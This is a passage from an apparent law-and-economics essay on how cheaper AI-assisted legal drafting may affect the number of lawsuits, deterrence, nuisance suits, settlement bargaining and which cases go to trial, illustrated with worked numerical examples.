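The share of self-represented cases is therefore weak evidence of whether people who would have hired lawyers are switching to representing themselves or new people are entering the courts. Suppose a court gets 100 cases a year, 11 of them without a lawyer. If six people switch, the share rises to 17% and the court still has 100 cases. If seven new people sue without lawyers instead, the share also rises to about 17%, but the court has 107 cases. The total number of cases would distinguish the two, but it also changes with the economy and the law. Shah and Levy interpret their federal filing data as pointing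 to entrants more than switchers, while Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that their data cannot support an explanation based on AI.

The National Center for State Courts' figures on judgments suggest that small disputes are far more common than large ones, so in state courts the band from $2,000 to $5,000 probably holds many more people than the band from $11,250 to $13,500. The balance between the bands also depends on how hard the paperwork was before. If suing without a lawyer used to take effort worth $3,000, people in this example would have sued only with lawyers, and only over claims above about $8,570. Cutting that effort to $600 would then bring in everyone with a claim between $2,000 and $8,570. Zhang and colleagues expect the effect to be weaker in proceedings that need only a short form, where there is little drafting to save.

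Switchers add no suits and save a lawyer's fee, but their chance of winning can fall. Suppose a person with a $12,000 claim expects to net $2,400 with a lawyer. Suing alone was worth $2,100 to her before AI and is worth $3,000 after it, so she switches and gains $600. Society saves $5,400 of legal work on her side, less any extra trouble her filings cause the defendant and the court. But her chance of winning drops from 70% to 30%, so the damages the defendant expects to pay fall from $8,400 to $3,600. If enough plaintiffs switch, and AI does not improve their odds, injurers in that kind of case have less reason to be careful.

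AI makes lawyers cheaper too. Abramowicz (2026), in *Law's Cost Disease*, finds it hard to predict whether more people will sue alone or more will hire lawyers, and thinks it depends on how much value a lawyer adds to what the client can get from AI directly. If the lawyer's fee falls to $4,000 and the cost of the lone plaintiff's effort falls to $600, the top cut-off drops to $8,500. No one then switches to suing alone, and people with claims between $8,500 and $11,250, who used to sue alone, now hire a lawyer. The bottom cut-off is still $2,000, so the number of suits is the same as before the fee fell.

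The model assumes that people know what claims they have, so it leaves out those who sue only after learning that they have one. Arbel (2025), in *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI*, draws on an older sociological account in which a person must first see that she has been harmed, then blame someone for it, and only then make a claim. He gives the example of a woman in Queens whom a family hired as a housekeeper for $600 a week but paid $300. She described herself as "stiffed," which a lawyer would translate as a breach of contract. A chatbot can make that translation, and the people it helps may have strong claims that they would have found worth bringing even at the old cost, had they known about them.

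The number of potential new lawsuits is very large. Arbel cites one estimate that Americans leave about 120 million legal problems unresolved each year and another that state courts handle about 100 million cases. If one in twenty of those unresolved problems became a lawsuit, state courts would have about 6% more cases.

### What one would have to know about the new suits

The savings on existing suits are easier to estimate, because they equal the number of suits times the fall in the plaintiff's cost per suit, and both can be measured. The effect of the new suits depends on what they cost plaintiffs, defendants and courts, and on the value of the harm they prevent minus the cost of the extra care. If that net benefit exceeds the cost of the new suits, cheaper suing is good for society even before counting the savings on existing suits. If it is smaller, the shortfall has to be subtracted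 from those savings.

Estimating deterrence is the hard step. Shavell points out that a government trying to judge the right number of suits has to estimate what precautions cost and how well they work. Studies of deterrence are inconclusive even for car accidents, and we have no reason to think we know more about withheld deposits or credit report errors.

The effect of cheaper drafting depends on whether precautions are effective. Suppose AI cuts the victim's cost of suing from $5,000 to $1,000 in the two versions of the model from Shavell's *The Level of Litigation*. When care is ineffective, the loss above which suits are socially worthwhile falls from $22,888 to about $20,500. But victims now sue over any loss above $1,000, so the range of losses that lead to wasteful suits widens from about $17,900 to about $19,500. When care is effective, the threshold falls from $1,151 to about $1,000,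 which is also the loss above which victims now sue, so the earlier shortage of suits almost disappears.

Similarly, Shavell had proved in 1982 that no single tax or subsidy on suits leads people to sue when and only when they should, because the right amount depends on how much harm the threat of suit prevents in each situation. Cheaper drafting lowers the cost of suing most in cases that take the most writing, and the amount of writing has no obvious link to the harm that the threat of suit prevents.

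The social value of the new suits also depends on whom the entrants sue. Some injurers have never faced a realistic threat, because each victim loses too little to justify paying a lawyer. For example, a landlord can keep $1,500 deposits without cause if a suit costs the tenant $2,000. If the cost falls to $600, he faces a serious threat for the first time, and the full value of *D* is at stake. But if a supermarket chain already defends hundreds of injury claims a year, a few more suits over smaller injuries add to its legal bill and barely change how often it mops the floor. Filing data that sorted entrants by how much the defendant had been sued before would therefore be a better guide to social value than the total number of new suits.

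The formula also assumes that the award equals the loss, but the law sometimes sets it higher on purpose. Abramowicz observes that lawmakers may have granted broad rights because they expected few people to enforce them, and may have raised penalties for the same reason. In copyright cases, for example, an owner can choose damages set by statute instead of her actual loss. If lawmakers expect one victim in ten to sue over a $100 loss, an award of $1,000 makes the injurer pay for the harm he does on average. If cheap drafting leads all ten to sue, he pays ten times the harm, and each plaintiff's incentive to sue is $900 greater than if the award equaled her loss. Abramowicz contrasts this with employment discrimination, where only a small percentage of people who believe they are victims pursue a claim. If legislators wanted all of them to have redress, more suits would fulfill that intent.

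The entrants' chance of winning is the other unknown. Arbel warns that the costs that keep out good claims also keep out abusive ones, that most estimates of unmet need count only the good ones, and that nobody can confidently predict the net effect of removing the barrier. *The New Pro Se* (2026) suggests that merit may matter less to the decision to file once a complaint costs little to produce, and finds that courts dismiss complaints with signs of AI drafting more often than others. Because people can bring meritless suits against careful and careless injurers alike, the threat of such suits gives injurers no reason to take precautions. These suits can therefore add to everyone's legal costs and leave *D* close to zero.

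## Weak claims and believable threats

People use the word "frivolous" for at least four kinds of claim, and cheaper litigation affects each of them differently.

A baseless claim, such as one for injuries from a drug the plaintiff never took, has no support in fact or law. Some people now use AI to file such claims. *A surge of AI-generated lawsuits is causing servicers pain* (Lee, 2026) reports that lawyers for mortgage servicers, the companies that collect loan payments, keep finding debunked legal arguments and invented citations in suits by people without lawyers. A debunked argument cannot win, but a complaint can be true even if its citations are invented.

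A weak claim has some support but will probably lose. It may still be true. For example, a factory's chemicals may have made a neighbor ill, but the neighbor may have no way to prove it. A negative-value claim would cost the plaintiff more to pursue to judgment than the expected award. A tenant's claim for a withheld deposit, for example, can have negative value because it is too small to cover a lawyer's fee, even if the claim is valid and the tenant would probably win.

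The table shows what four hypothetical claims are worth to the plaintiff if she takes them to judgment, first at a cost of $3,000 and then at $200.

| Claim | Chance of winning | Award | Expected award | Worth at $3,000 | Worth at $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseless | 0% | $20,000 | $0 | −$3,000 | −$200 |
| Weak | 5% | $20,000 | $1,000 | −$2,000 | $800 |
| Weak, high stakes | 5% | $400,000 | $20,000 | $17,000 | $19,800 |
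| Valid but small | 90% | $1,500 | $1,350 | −$1,650 | $1,150 |

When a trial costs $3,000, every claim except the high-stakes one has negative value, but when the cost falls to $200, only the baseless claim does. A large enough saving makes both the weak claim and the small valid claim worth taking to trial, but it can't do the same for the baseless claim, which has no chance of winning.

### How a threat earns a settlement

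The weak claim in the table has a 5% chance of winning $20,000. If suing costs $3,000, the plaintiff would lose $2,000 on average by going to judgment. A defendant who knows this can ignore her threat to sue because it is not believable.

If AI cuts her cost to $200, she gains $800 on average by going ahead, so the threat becomes believable. If the defendant's lawyers charge $10,000, a trial costs him $11,000 on average, including $1,000 in expected damages. Any settlement between $800 and $11,000 therefore leaves both of them better off than a trial. If they split the difference, she collects $5,900 on a claim with an expected award of $1,000.

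Few people could take a case to judgment for $200, since the federal filing fee alone is about $400. But this threat to sue is believable at any cost below $1,000.

The plaintiff's cost of suing determines whether her threat is believable, and the defendant's cost largely determines how much he will pay to settle. If AI also cuts the defense cost to $500, the top of the settlement range falls to $1,500 and the midpoint to $1,150. Her threat is still believable, but she gets little more than the claim is worth.

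Under the English rule, the same plaintiff would have a 95% chance of paying both sides' costs. Even if her own costs are only $200, a $10,000 defense would leave her paying $9,690 on average, so her threat to sue is not believable. With a $500 defense, she would pay $665 on average and her threat is believable, but the defendant would pay no more than $1,035 to settle.

### Claims that are cheap to file and costly to answer

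A plaintiff can sometimes collect even when everyone knows she would never go to trial. Rosenberg and Shavell (1985), in *A Model in Which Suits Are Brought for Their Nuisance Value*, traced this to the rule that a defendant who doesn't respond loses by default. In their examples, filing costs the plaintiff $25 and defending the suit costs the defendant $200.

| | Weak claim | Valid but small claim | Strong claim |
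|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning at trial | 1% | 70% | 70% |
| Award | $1,000 | $300 | $1,000 |
| Plaintiff's cost of going through trial | $100 | $250 | $250 |
| Expected award | $10 | $210 | $700 |
| Would she go to trial? | No | No | Yes |
| Most the defendant will pay to settle | $200 | $200 | $900 |

Suppose the plaintiff with the weak claim sues and demands $180 to settle. If the defendant ignores her, he loses $1,000 by default. If he defends the case, he spends $200 and she drops it. Paying her $180 is his cheapest choice. She profits whenever filing costs her less than defending costs him, unless the award is smaller than the defense cost.

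The plaintiffs with a 1% and a 70% chance of winning can both collect up to $200, so the settlement depends on the defense cost and not on merit. The model is therefore a fair description of nuisance suits and of how some valid small claims get paid.

Rosenberg and Shavell thought that a motion to dismiss was the defendant's only fairly cheap response, and that a sufficiently skilled plaintiff could draft a complaint that survived it. The defendant would then have to gather evidence for summary judgment. A chatbot can now supply some of that drafting skill, although courts dismiss complaints that show signs of AI drafting more often than they dismiss others.

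In *Suing Solely to Extract a Settlement Offer*, Bebchuk (1987) doubted that this mechanism explains most such suits, because in many cases the defendant has to spend very little before the plaintiff must start spending too. AI probably strengthens his objection, since it can draft a routine answer as easily as a complaint.

A defendant who faces many similar suits is also harder to pressure into settling, because he can spread some of his defense costs across them. In one of Rosenberg and Shavell's examples, a defendant expects 1,000 nuisance suits. Preparing the facts common to all of them costs $20,000, and each suit needs another $50 of work. His defense therefore costs $70 per suit, and nobody with a filing cost above $70 sues. Cheaper filing can remove this protection, because 1,000 people who would not spend $100 to collect $70 might well spend $25.

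The English rule eliminates nuisance suits in this model. A defendant who answers gets his $200 back when the plaintiff withdraws, so he has no reason to pay her. Rosenberg and Shavell did not recommend the rule on that basis, because it also changes people's willingness to bring every other kind of claim.

### What the defendant does not know

Bebchuk's explanation is that the defendant can't tell which plaintiffs would go to trial. A plaintiff knows better than he does how badly she was hurt and how much time and worry she will put up with. He may therefore offer them all a settlement.

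In an example from Shavell, with his amounts read as thousands of dollars, nine plaintiffs in ten have lost $100,000 and one in ten has lost $20,000. A trial would cost the plaintiff $30,000 and the defendant $25,000, so only the plaintiffs with large losses would go to trial, and each would net $70,000. If the defendant offers nothing, he pays $125,000 nine times in ten, or $112,500 on average. Offering everyone $70,000 is cheaper, and the plaintiffs with small losses then collect three and a half times what they lost.

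If plaintiffs with small losses made up more than 44% of the total, the defendant would do better to offer nothing. *The Effect of Frivolous Lawsuits on the Settlement of Litigation* (Katz, 1990) examines how many such people will sue. Settlement money attracts more of them until defendants become reluctant to pay. In Shavell's example, they would keep filing until they made up 44% of plaintiffs. Defendants would then make the $70,000 offer just often enough that one more such plaintiff would gain nothing by filing. If filing cost $14,000, defendants would make the offer to one claimant in five. If AI cut the filing cost to $1,400, they would make it to one in 50, and the share of genuine large claims that go to trial would rise from 80% to 98%, at $55,000 a trial.

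The harm comes from wasteful trials that honest plaintiffs and defendants would otherwise have avoided. It is easy to miss because the weak claimants gain almost nothing and their share of the claims does not change.

Bebchuk similarly found that when there are more negative-value suits, defendants make lower settlement offers, and more plaintiffs with good cases reject those offers and go to trial. But he also found that defendants offer less when either side's legal costs are lower, because settling then saves them less. If the mix of claims stayed the same, cheaper litigation would reduce what plaintiffs earn from weak claims.

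When a plaintiff doesn't know how strong the defense is, a refusal to settle can mean that her threat of trial is no longer believable. *Credible Pretrial Negotiation* (Nalebuff, 1987) studies this problem. Suppose a plaintiff claiming $20,000 has a 60% chance of winning against a careless defendant and a 10% chance against a careful one, half of defendants are careless, and a trial would cost each side $6,000. Her average chance is 35%, which makes her claim worth $7,000, so she would go to trial. She demands $10,000 to settle. If only careful defendants refuse, she learns from a refusal that her claim is worth $2,000, and she gives up. A careless defendant who foresees this will refuse too. In Nalebuff's model, she demands more than she otherwise would, so that enough defendants with poor defenses refuse for a trial to remain worthwhile.

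If AI cuts her cost to $1,000, this difficulty disappears. Even after she learns from a refusal that the defendant was careful, her claim is worth $2,000, so she would go to trial.

### Costs that come in stages

A plaintiff pays for a lawsuit in stages, and money she has already spent doesn't affect what she does next. Bebchuk showed in 1996 that this can make her threat to sue believable even when the whole case would cost more than she expects to win.

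Suppose a claim has an expected award of $5,000, and each side would spend $4,000 before trial and another $4,000 on the trial. The plaintiff would spend $8,000 in total, more than she expects to win. But once she has spent the first $4,000, she can expect to gain $1,000 by going to trial, so her threat to do so is believable. The defendant can expect to lose $9,000 at trial, so if they split the difference at that point, they settle for $5,000. That is more than the $4,000 she spent to get there, so suing is worthwhile, and a defendant who sees this will settle at the start.

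A plaintiff's threat to sue is believable only if she would pay for the last stage, the trial. If the expected award were $3,000, she would not pay $4,000 for the trial, and the defendant could wait for her to give up. Cutting the cost of the first stage to $500 would not help, because she would still drop the case before trial. AI saves most on early paperwork and least on trials, so it does less to make threats believable when the plaintiff would need a lawyer in court. Someone who represents herself and has time to spare pays much less for the trial.

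A plaintiff can also make the later stages cheap by paying for them in advance. For example, if a plaintiff's in-house lawyer earns a flat salary, more litigation costs nothing extra unless the lawyer has other work to do (Rasmusen 1998). Similarly, a monthly chatbot subscription lets a plaintiff draft another motion at no extra charge.

A lawyer who defends disability-access suits says in *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom 2026) that self-represented plaintiffs using AI don't worry about the cost or the time, and reply to her filings within an hour. She was describing at least four cases and she represents the defendants, but her account matches what the theory predicts when continuing a suit costs almost nothing.

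### Unvetted claims in mass injury litigation

American courts were handling cheap claims on a large scale before chatbots existed. Since 1968, federal courts have been able to send similar cases from around the country to one judge for the pretrial stages, an arrangement called multidistrict litigation. *What Defense Litigators Need to Know About the New Federal Rule* (Johnston, Feldon and Halkias, 2026) reports that these proceedings held more than 60% of pending federal civil cases at the end of fiscal year 2024. K&L Gates' *FRCP 16.1 Arrives* (2026) counts 341,572 cases in 157 proceedings in December 2025. Many of them concern drugs, medical devices and other products.

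A lawyer paid by contingency fee normally has good reason to check a claim before taking it. Engstrom and Venook (2023), in *Harnessing Common Benefit Fees to Promote MDL Integrity*, explain why this does not hold in mass litigation. Lawyers recruit clients through advertising and buy names from businesses that generate claims for profit. A small committee of lawyers does most of the common work, so the other lawyers can add a client at little cost and may get a share of a settlement. Judges have sometimes given the well-paid committee seats to the lawyers with the most clients. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, one lawyer submitted more than 40,000 claims, of which at least 39,000 were bogus, including those of two supposed deckhands, a dog and a man who had died five years before the explosion.

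The cost to a lawyer of adding one more claim can fall almost to zero. In the litigation over 3M's military earplugs, lawyers initially placed claims on a docket with no filing fee. It held more than 265,000 claims, according to a March count in Bloomberg Law's *3M's Request for Combat Earplug Users to Pay Filing Fee Blasted*.

A subcommittee of the federal rules advisers reported in 2018 that usually 20% to 30% of these claims were unsupported, and that the share might reach 40% or 50% in some litigations. In the unsupported claims, the claimants had not used the product, had not suffered the injury, or had sued too late. The defense lawyers' group DRI quotes the report. *Clarity on the Two "Rules Problems"* (Lawyers for Civil Justice, 2024), a submission from a coalition of corporations and defense lawyers, collected these figures.

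| Litigation | Claims | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Mentor surgical slings | 850 | 75% |
| Ethicon pelvic mesh | 46,511 | 53% |
| Zofran, an anti-nausea drug | 751 | 40% |
| Vioxx, a painkiller | 48,362 | 32% |
| Abilify, a psychiatric drug | 2,812 | 19% |
| 3M earplugs | 316,275 | 15% |

These percentages mix different kinds of failure. In the Mentor cases, the judge ruled against only 100 of the 850 plaintiffs, while 458 cases ended by agreement between the two sides. The Vioxx figure counts people who did not meet the terms of a settlement. The lead lawyer for the Vioxx plaintiffs, quoted by Engstrom and Venook, said that a couple of thousand of about 45,000 claimants could not produce a medical record that they had taken the drug, which is roughly 4%, compared with the 32% who went unpaid. The 3M figure includes duplicate claims and people who never answered the court's questions.

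Rave (2023), in *Multidistrict Litigation and the Field of Dreams*, traces the often repeated estimate that 30% to 40% of claims lack merit to the Vioxx settlement alone, and knows of no serious study of the question. He adds that a plaintiffs' lawyer may drop a reasonable case that a judge has picked for a test trial, because a loss would lower the value of her other cases. He still thinks the flow of weaker claims is probably real. Engstrom and Venook decline to estimate an overall share and point out that most injury suits outside mass litigation are genuine. In a 2005 survey, only 3% of federal trial judges called groundless litigation a large or very large problem.

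The best evidence of baseless claims comes from cases in which judges asked for simple proof. In litigation over welding fumes, an order that each plaintiff certify a doctor's diagnosis reportedly halved the number of pending cases. In the 3M litigation, the judge dismissed about 20,000 claims that lacked basic proof of military service. But the same litigation can include large numbers of unsupported claims and thousands of good ones. 3M lost several test trials, and Bloomberg Law's *3M Closes on Defective Earplug Litigation Spanning 390,000 Cases* (2025) puts the final count above 390,000.

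Mass litigation is an imperfect guide to how AI may affect lawsuits, because the lawyers who decided to file were paid by volume and often didn't know whether their clients had been hurt. A tenant who uses a chatbot to sue over her deposit knows whether the landlord kept it. Mass litigation is a better guide to what happens when firms use AI to sign up clients in bulk, although the same software could check those clients' medical records more cheaply.

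### What Rule 16.1 asks of judges

Rule 16.1, a new federal rule on multidistrict litigation, took effect on December 1, 2025. Under the text the Supreme Court (2025) adopted, the judge "should" hold an early management conference and order the parties to submit a report beforehand. Unless the judge decides otherwise, the report must give the parties' initial views on how and when they will exchange information about the factual basis of their claims and defenses. After the conference, the judge should issue an order that controls the case.

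Rule 16.1 neither requires anyone to produce evidence nor sets a penalty for claims without it. According to the committee note quoted in Crowell & Moring's *FRCP 16.1 Now in Play for MDLs*, its drafters were responding to the concern that some lawyers had filed claims without the inquiry that Rule 11(b) already required. Judges still choose how to check claims, and many use fact sheets, on which plaintiffs give basic details of their injury under oath. A stricter method, the *Lone Pine* order, also requires expert evidence that the product caused each plaintiff's injury. Engstrom and Venook object that this can exclude valid claims, since plaintiffs may have to prove their cases before discovery.

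Some judges had moved in this direction before the rule took effect. Johnston and colleagues, who represent defendants, cite a May 2025 order in litigation over the contraceptive Depo-Provera that set up a process for finding deficient complaints, with deadlines for fixing them. In the litigation over firefighting foam, an August 2025 order required every plaintiff to submit medical records and proof of exposure, but by then the case had been going for almost seven years. Sidley's *New Year, New Rule* (2026) also describes judges as receptive to early vetting.

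### The case for making small threats believable

Rave replies to defendants that a claim can have negative value and still be valid. Expert testimony may cost more than one person's injury is worth, and he sees no obvious reason why a defendant should benefit from that. Some new claimants had a strong claim all along and learned of it from a lawyer's advertisement. He compares mass litigation to a new highway, which can fill with traffic without that proving it was a mistake to build.

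Rave also doubts that baseless claims extract much money. Defendants in mass litigation can refuse to pay them, write proof requirements into a settlement and build a reputation for fighting. Combining the cases lowers the defendant's cost of answering each claim as well as the plaintiff's cost of bringing it. Defendants often ask for their state cases to join the federal proceeding, which suggests they find it useful. But Rave concedes that weak claims shift the work of sorting claims from plaintiffs' lawyers to defendants and courts.

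A believable threat to sue can also create the deterrence that was missing in the example with the $100 loss. In a similar example of Shavell's, an accident costs the victim $1,000, and a $10 precaution lowers its chance from 10% to 1%. Suing costs the victim $3,000 and defending costs the injurer $2,000, so victims don't sue, injurers don't take the precaution, and accidents cost an average of $100 per injurer.

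Suppose AI cuts the victim's cost to $400. She can now credibly demand a settlement, which would fall between $600 and $3,000. Even at $600, spending $10 on the precaution saves an injurer $54 on average. Social cost falls to $20 per injurer if every claim settles at no cost, and to $44 if every claim goes to trial. A believable threat is enough to make the injurer take the precaution, and most of the legal work may never happen.

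Settlements above the loss can also make injurers too careful, and Shavell thinks that suits without merit do this while discouraging useful activities. Stone and Miceli (2013), in *The Impact of Frivolous Lawsuits on Deterrence*, ask whether even frivolous suits might sometimes help by leading people to do less of something risky. That could matter where injurers avoid paying for much of the harm they cause, but it is a crude remedy because such suits are also brought against people whose activities are safe.

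To prevent nuisance settlements, Rosenberg and Shavell later proposed letting defendants bar settlement of a claim in advance, so that nobody could sue merely to be paid off. Sichelman replied in *Why Barring Settlement Bars Legitimate Suits* that the option would also stop legitimate claims.

Whether cheaper suits benefit society depends on how many bad claims come with the good ones. In Shavell's example with the cheaper suit, 100 injurers take a precaution that cuts their accidents from ten to one, and society gains $5,600 even if that one claim goes to trial. A baseless suit that went to trial would cost the two sides $2,400 and prevent no accidents. It would take more than two baseless trials for every valid one to use up the gain, but far fewer if the precaution were less effective.

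## Settlement, trial and the cases that reach judgment

Trial is the most expensive stage of a lawsuit, so cheaper litigation can raise or lower total legal spending by changing how many suits settle, even if the number of suits stays the same. It also changes which suits settle, which matters to anyone who uses court records to judge the merit of the suits people bring.

### The settlement range

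Suppose a plaintiff and a defendant have finished discovery and are negotiating over damages of *L*. She puts her chance of winning at *p*, and he puts it at *r*. To reach a judgment, she would still have to spend *a* and he would still have to spend *b*. She expects to net *p* × *L* − *a* from a trial, so she won't settle for less. He expects a trial to cost him *r* × *L* + *b*, so he won't pay more. The settlement range lies between these two amounts.

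If her minimum is higher than his maximum, no offer suits them both and the case goes to trial. That happens when

(*p* − *r*) × *L* > *a* + *b*.

The left side is the difference between the awards the two sides expect, and the right side is the combined cost of a trial. Klerman and Lee, in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, trace the condition to work by William Landes, Richard Posner and John Gould in the early 1970s. They point out that a case with no settlement range must go to trial, but that the two sides may still fail to agree when a range exists.

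Suppose a plaintiff gives a $100,000 claim a 60% chance of success and the defendant gives it a 50% chance, so their expected awards differ by $10,000. The last column shows what happens if better forecasts lower the plaintiff's estimate to 55%.

| | $15,000 a side | $4,000 a side | $4,000 a side, better forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least the plaintiff will accept | $45,000 | $56,000 | $51,000 |
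| Most the defendant will pay | $65,000 | $54,000 | $54,000 |
| Result | Settlement | Trial | Settlement |

Thompson (2024), in *AI and the law*, uses the difference between the first two columns to predict that more disputes will end in court if AI makes trial lawyers cheaper for both sides. In that case, the lowest settlement the plaintiff would accept rises and the highest the defendant would pay falls.

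The effect is weaker if only the plaintiff saves. When her cost falls to $4,000 and his stays at $15,000, the settlement range is $56,000 to $65,000, so the case still settles. The midpoint rises from $55,000 to $60,500. A plaintiff who uses a chatbot against a defendant who still pays lawyers may therefore get a higher settlement without a trial.

The savings also have to come late in the case. By Hannaford-Agor and Waters' figures for a car-accident case, each side still has about $28,900 to pay after discovery and settlement talks. On a claim for $100,000, the two sides' estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning would have to differ by 58 percentage points before they preferred a trial. If AI halved only the cost of pretrial motions, the gap would have to be 54 points. Thompson cites a 2023 experiment in which AI sped up legal tasks by 12% to 32%. A 32% cut in all the remaining costs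 would lower the gap to 39 points. Models have improved a great deal since then, and an 80% cut would lower it to 12 points, but much of the cost of a trial is for people's time in the courtroom.

Under the English rule the two sides disagree about who will pay the legal bills as well as the damages, so the case goes to trial when

(*p* − *r*) × (*L* + *a* + *b*) > *a* + *b*.

If the combined cost of a trial is $10,500, the case in the table settles under the American rule, because the parties' disagreement is worth only $10,000. Under the English rule the disagreement is worth $11,050, so the case goes to trial. Thompson finds that cheaper litigation leads to more trials under either rule.

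### Forecasts of the verdict

Thompson's prediction assumes that the two sides' estimates stay fixed, although he notes that AI might change them too. He cites Gans (2024), who studied demand for AI that accurately predicts trial outcomes, and Casey and Niblett (2020), who examined how "robot judges" would affect litigation and settlement. If a machine decided cases and both sides could run it beforehand, their estimates, *p* and *r*, would be equal, and the two sides would have nothing to gain from a trial.

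Short of that, AI reduces the number of trials only if it cuts disagreement by a larger proportion than it cuts the cost of a trial. When a trial costs each side $15,000, the case in the table settles if the two sides' estimates are within 30 points of each other, but when it costs each side $4,000, the estimates have to be within eight. If AI cut the cost of a trial by three-quarters and disagreement by half, there would be more trials.

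AI forecasts may not bring the two sides closer together, because a chatbot that has read only the plaintiff's account will base its forecast on it. If the chatbot persuades her that she has a 70% chance of winning a $100,000 claim, while the defendant still thinks her chance is 50%, she values the claim at $20,000 more than the defendant does. The case then goes to trial unless a trial would cost the two sides at least $20,000 combined.

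### When one side knows more

Settlement talks can also fail because one side knows something the other doesn't. A doctor may know that she misread a scan, or a patient may know that his back still hurts. *The Priest-Klein hypotheses* (Lee and Klerman, 2016) describes Bebchuk's 1984 model of this problem, in which the party with less information makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer and the other party accepts it or goes to trial.

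Suppose each defendant knows his chance of losing a $100,000 case, and the plaintiff knows only that it is somewhere between 20% and 80%, with every value equally likely. A trial costs each side $15,000. A higher settlement demand brings in more from each defendant who accepts, but more defendants refuse it. The plaintiff's best demand is $65,000. Defendants with more than a 50% chance of losing pay it, and the others go to trial. Plaintiffs win 35% of these trials, but would win 50% if every case went to trial.

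If only the plaintiffs know the odds, the defendant's best offer is $35,000. Plaintiffs with weak cases accept it, and those with strong cases go to trial and win 65% of the time. The table shows what happens in both situations when trials cost less.

| Who knows the odds | Trial cost per side | Cases that go to trial | Plaintiffs' win rate at trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | $15,000 | 50% | 35% |
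| Defendants | $4,000 | 87% | 46% |
| Plaintiffs | $15,000 | 50% | 65% |
| Plaintiffs | $4,000 | 87% | 54% |

When trials are cheaper, the party with less information drives a harder bargain, because it loses less if the other side rejects its offer. More cases then go to trial, and the tried cases look more like disputes as a whole, so the win rate moves toward 50%.

AI could offset this if it also gave the less informed side more information, for example by checking a patient's medical records for signs of a mistake. If the plaintiff knew that the defendant's chance of losing was between 40% and 60%, the share of cases going to trial would fall from 87% to 60% when trial costs each side $4,000. At $15,000 a side, all cases would settle.

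The best evidence that information affects settlement comes from Studdert and Mello's (2007) study of medical malpractice, which Klerman and Lee describe. Experts reviewed the files of settled and tried claims and judged whether the doctor had made an error. Of the claims that involved an error, 10% went to trial, compared with 23% of those that did not. This is what the model predicts if doctors know more than patients about what went wrong.

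### The private and the social motive to settle

At $4,000 a side, the plaintiff with a 60% estimate expects to net $56,000 from a trial, and the defendant expects it to cost him $54,000. Together they expect a trial to leave them $2,000 better off than any settlement would, but they can't both be right. Whatever the verdict, the trial costs them $8,000 between them and costs the court *k*. They go to trial because their estimates of the expected judgment differ by $10,000, which is more than their combined costs, but that difference is no gain to society. At $15,000 a side they would have settled and avoided all these costs, so cheaper trials can increase total spending on trials.

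The trial is worth its cost to society only if it benefits other people by more than $8,000 plus *k*. The parties ignore that benefit, as well as the court's cost. The difference between the private and social value of a trial is therefore

(*p* − *r*) × *L* + *k* − the benefit to others.

Shavell studied this difference in *The Level of Litigation* and wrote that earlier economic literature on settlement had not focused on it. In his model, an injurer and a victim with the same information always settle, which is best for society. If only the victim knows her loss, the injurer offers a sum that many victims accept, but those with the largest losses refuse it and go to trial.

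Shavell argues that these trials waste money. A trial establishes the victim's true loss, but the injurer chose how careful to be before he knew whom he would hurt, so only the average loss could have influenced him. A settlement can already reflect that average. The private motive to settle is therefore too weak, and because neither side pays the court's costs, still more cases go to trial.

Two common objections to settlement are that it lets injurers off cheaply and encourages people to sue. Shavell answers that a government could deal with either problem by changing what the parties pay, without the expense of trials. He also shows that settlement makes more suits worthwhile for society. In his example with ineffective care, settling cuts the total cost of a suit from $16,000 to $7,000, which lowers the loss above which suits benefit society from $22,888 to $16,832. Victims still sue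 over any loss above $5,000, so there are still too many suits.

Shavell accepts that the parties may settle too often in other situations, because they ignore the deterrent effect of a trial. The example with informed defendants shows how this could happen under a negligence rule. Every defendant who settles pays $65,000, whether his chance of losing was 55% or 80%, so reckless defendants who settle pay no more than the others. A court might distinguish between them at trial. Spier (1997) later studied the private and social incentives to settle under negligence.

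### Why close cases go to trial

*The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Priest and Klein, 1984) examined which cases reach a verdict. Its analysis implied that tried cases are not a fair sample of all disputes, which shaped how researchers use court data.

In their model, the facts of a case fall somewhere on a scale, and the legal standard is a threshold on that scale. Suppose a court will find a driver negligent if he was going faster than 40 miles an hour on a wet road. His actual speed determines who would win, but neither side knows it exactly. Each side's estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5 miles an hour, so it is usually within five miles an hour of the truth. In the table, $100,000 is at stake and the plaintiff's estimate is always five miles an hour higher than the defendant's.

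| Plaintiff's and defendant's estimates of the speed | Their estimates of her chance of winning | Difference in expected award | At $15,000 a side | At $4,000 a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 and 50 | 99.9% and 97.7% | $2,000 | Settlement | Settlement |
| 50 and 45 | 97.7% and 84% | $14,000 | Settlement | Trial |
| 45 and 40 | 84% and 50% | $34,000 | Trial | Trial |
| 40 and 35 | 50% and 16% | $34,000 | Trial | Trial |
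| 35 and 30 | 16% and 2.3% | $14,000 | Settlement | Trial |
| 30 and 25 | 2.3% and 0.1% | $2,000 | Settlement | Settlement |

The same disagreement about a driver's speed matters a great deal if he was close to the speed that would make him liable, but hardly at all if he was far from it. If he was doing 60, both sides know he will lose, so they settle. When trials are expensive, only close cases go to trial.

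As both sides estimate the facts more accurately, the cases that go to trial lie closer to the legal threshold for liability. About as many then fall just above it as just below it, so the plaintiffs' win rate approaches 50%. This is true wherever the law sets the threshold and however strong or weak most claims are, provided both sides have the same amount at stake. If the defendant has more to lose, perhaps because a verdict would harm his reputation, he settles more of the cases he might lose, and plaintiffs win less than half of the cases that go to trial.

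In this model, AI widens the band of cases that reach a verdict by making trials cheaper, as the last column shows, but narrows it by improving estimates. The effect on the win rate depends on what kind of dispute is most common. Suppose plaintiffs would win 300 of 1,000 disputes. If only the 40 closest cases go to trial, plaintiffs might win 20, or 50%. If lower costs bring 200 cases to trial, the additional ones come mostly from the larger group that plaintiffs would lose, so plaintiffs might win 80, or 40%, even though the disputes themselves have not changed.

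### What a win rate can reveal

The prediction that plaintiffs win 50% of trials has not held up well. Shavell showed in 1996 that plaintiffs can win any proportion of trials when one side knows more than the other, as the range from 35% to 65% in the earlier table suggests. Gelbach (2016) found the same when each side has its own estimate of the odds, as in the original trial condition.

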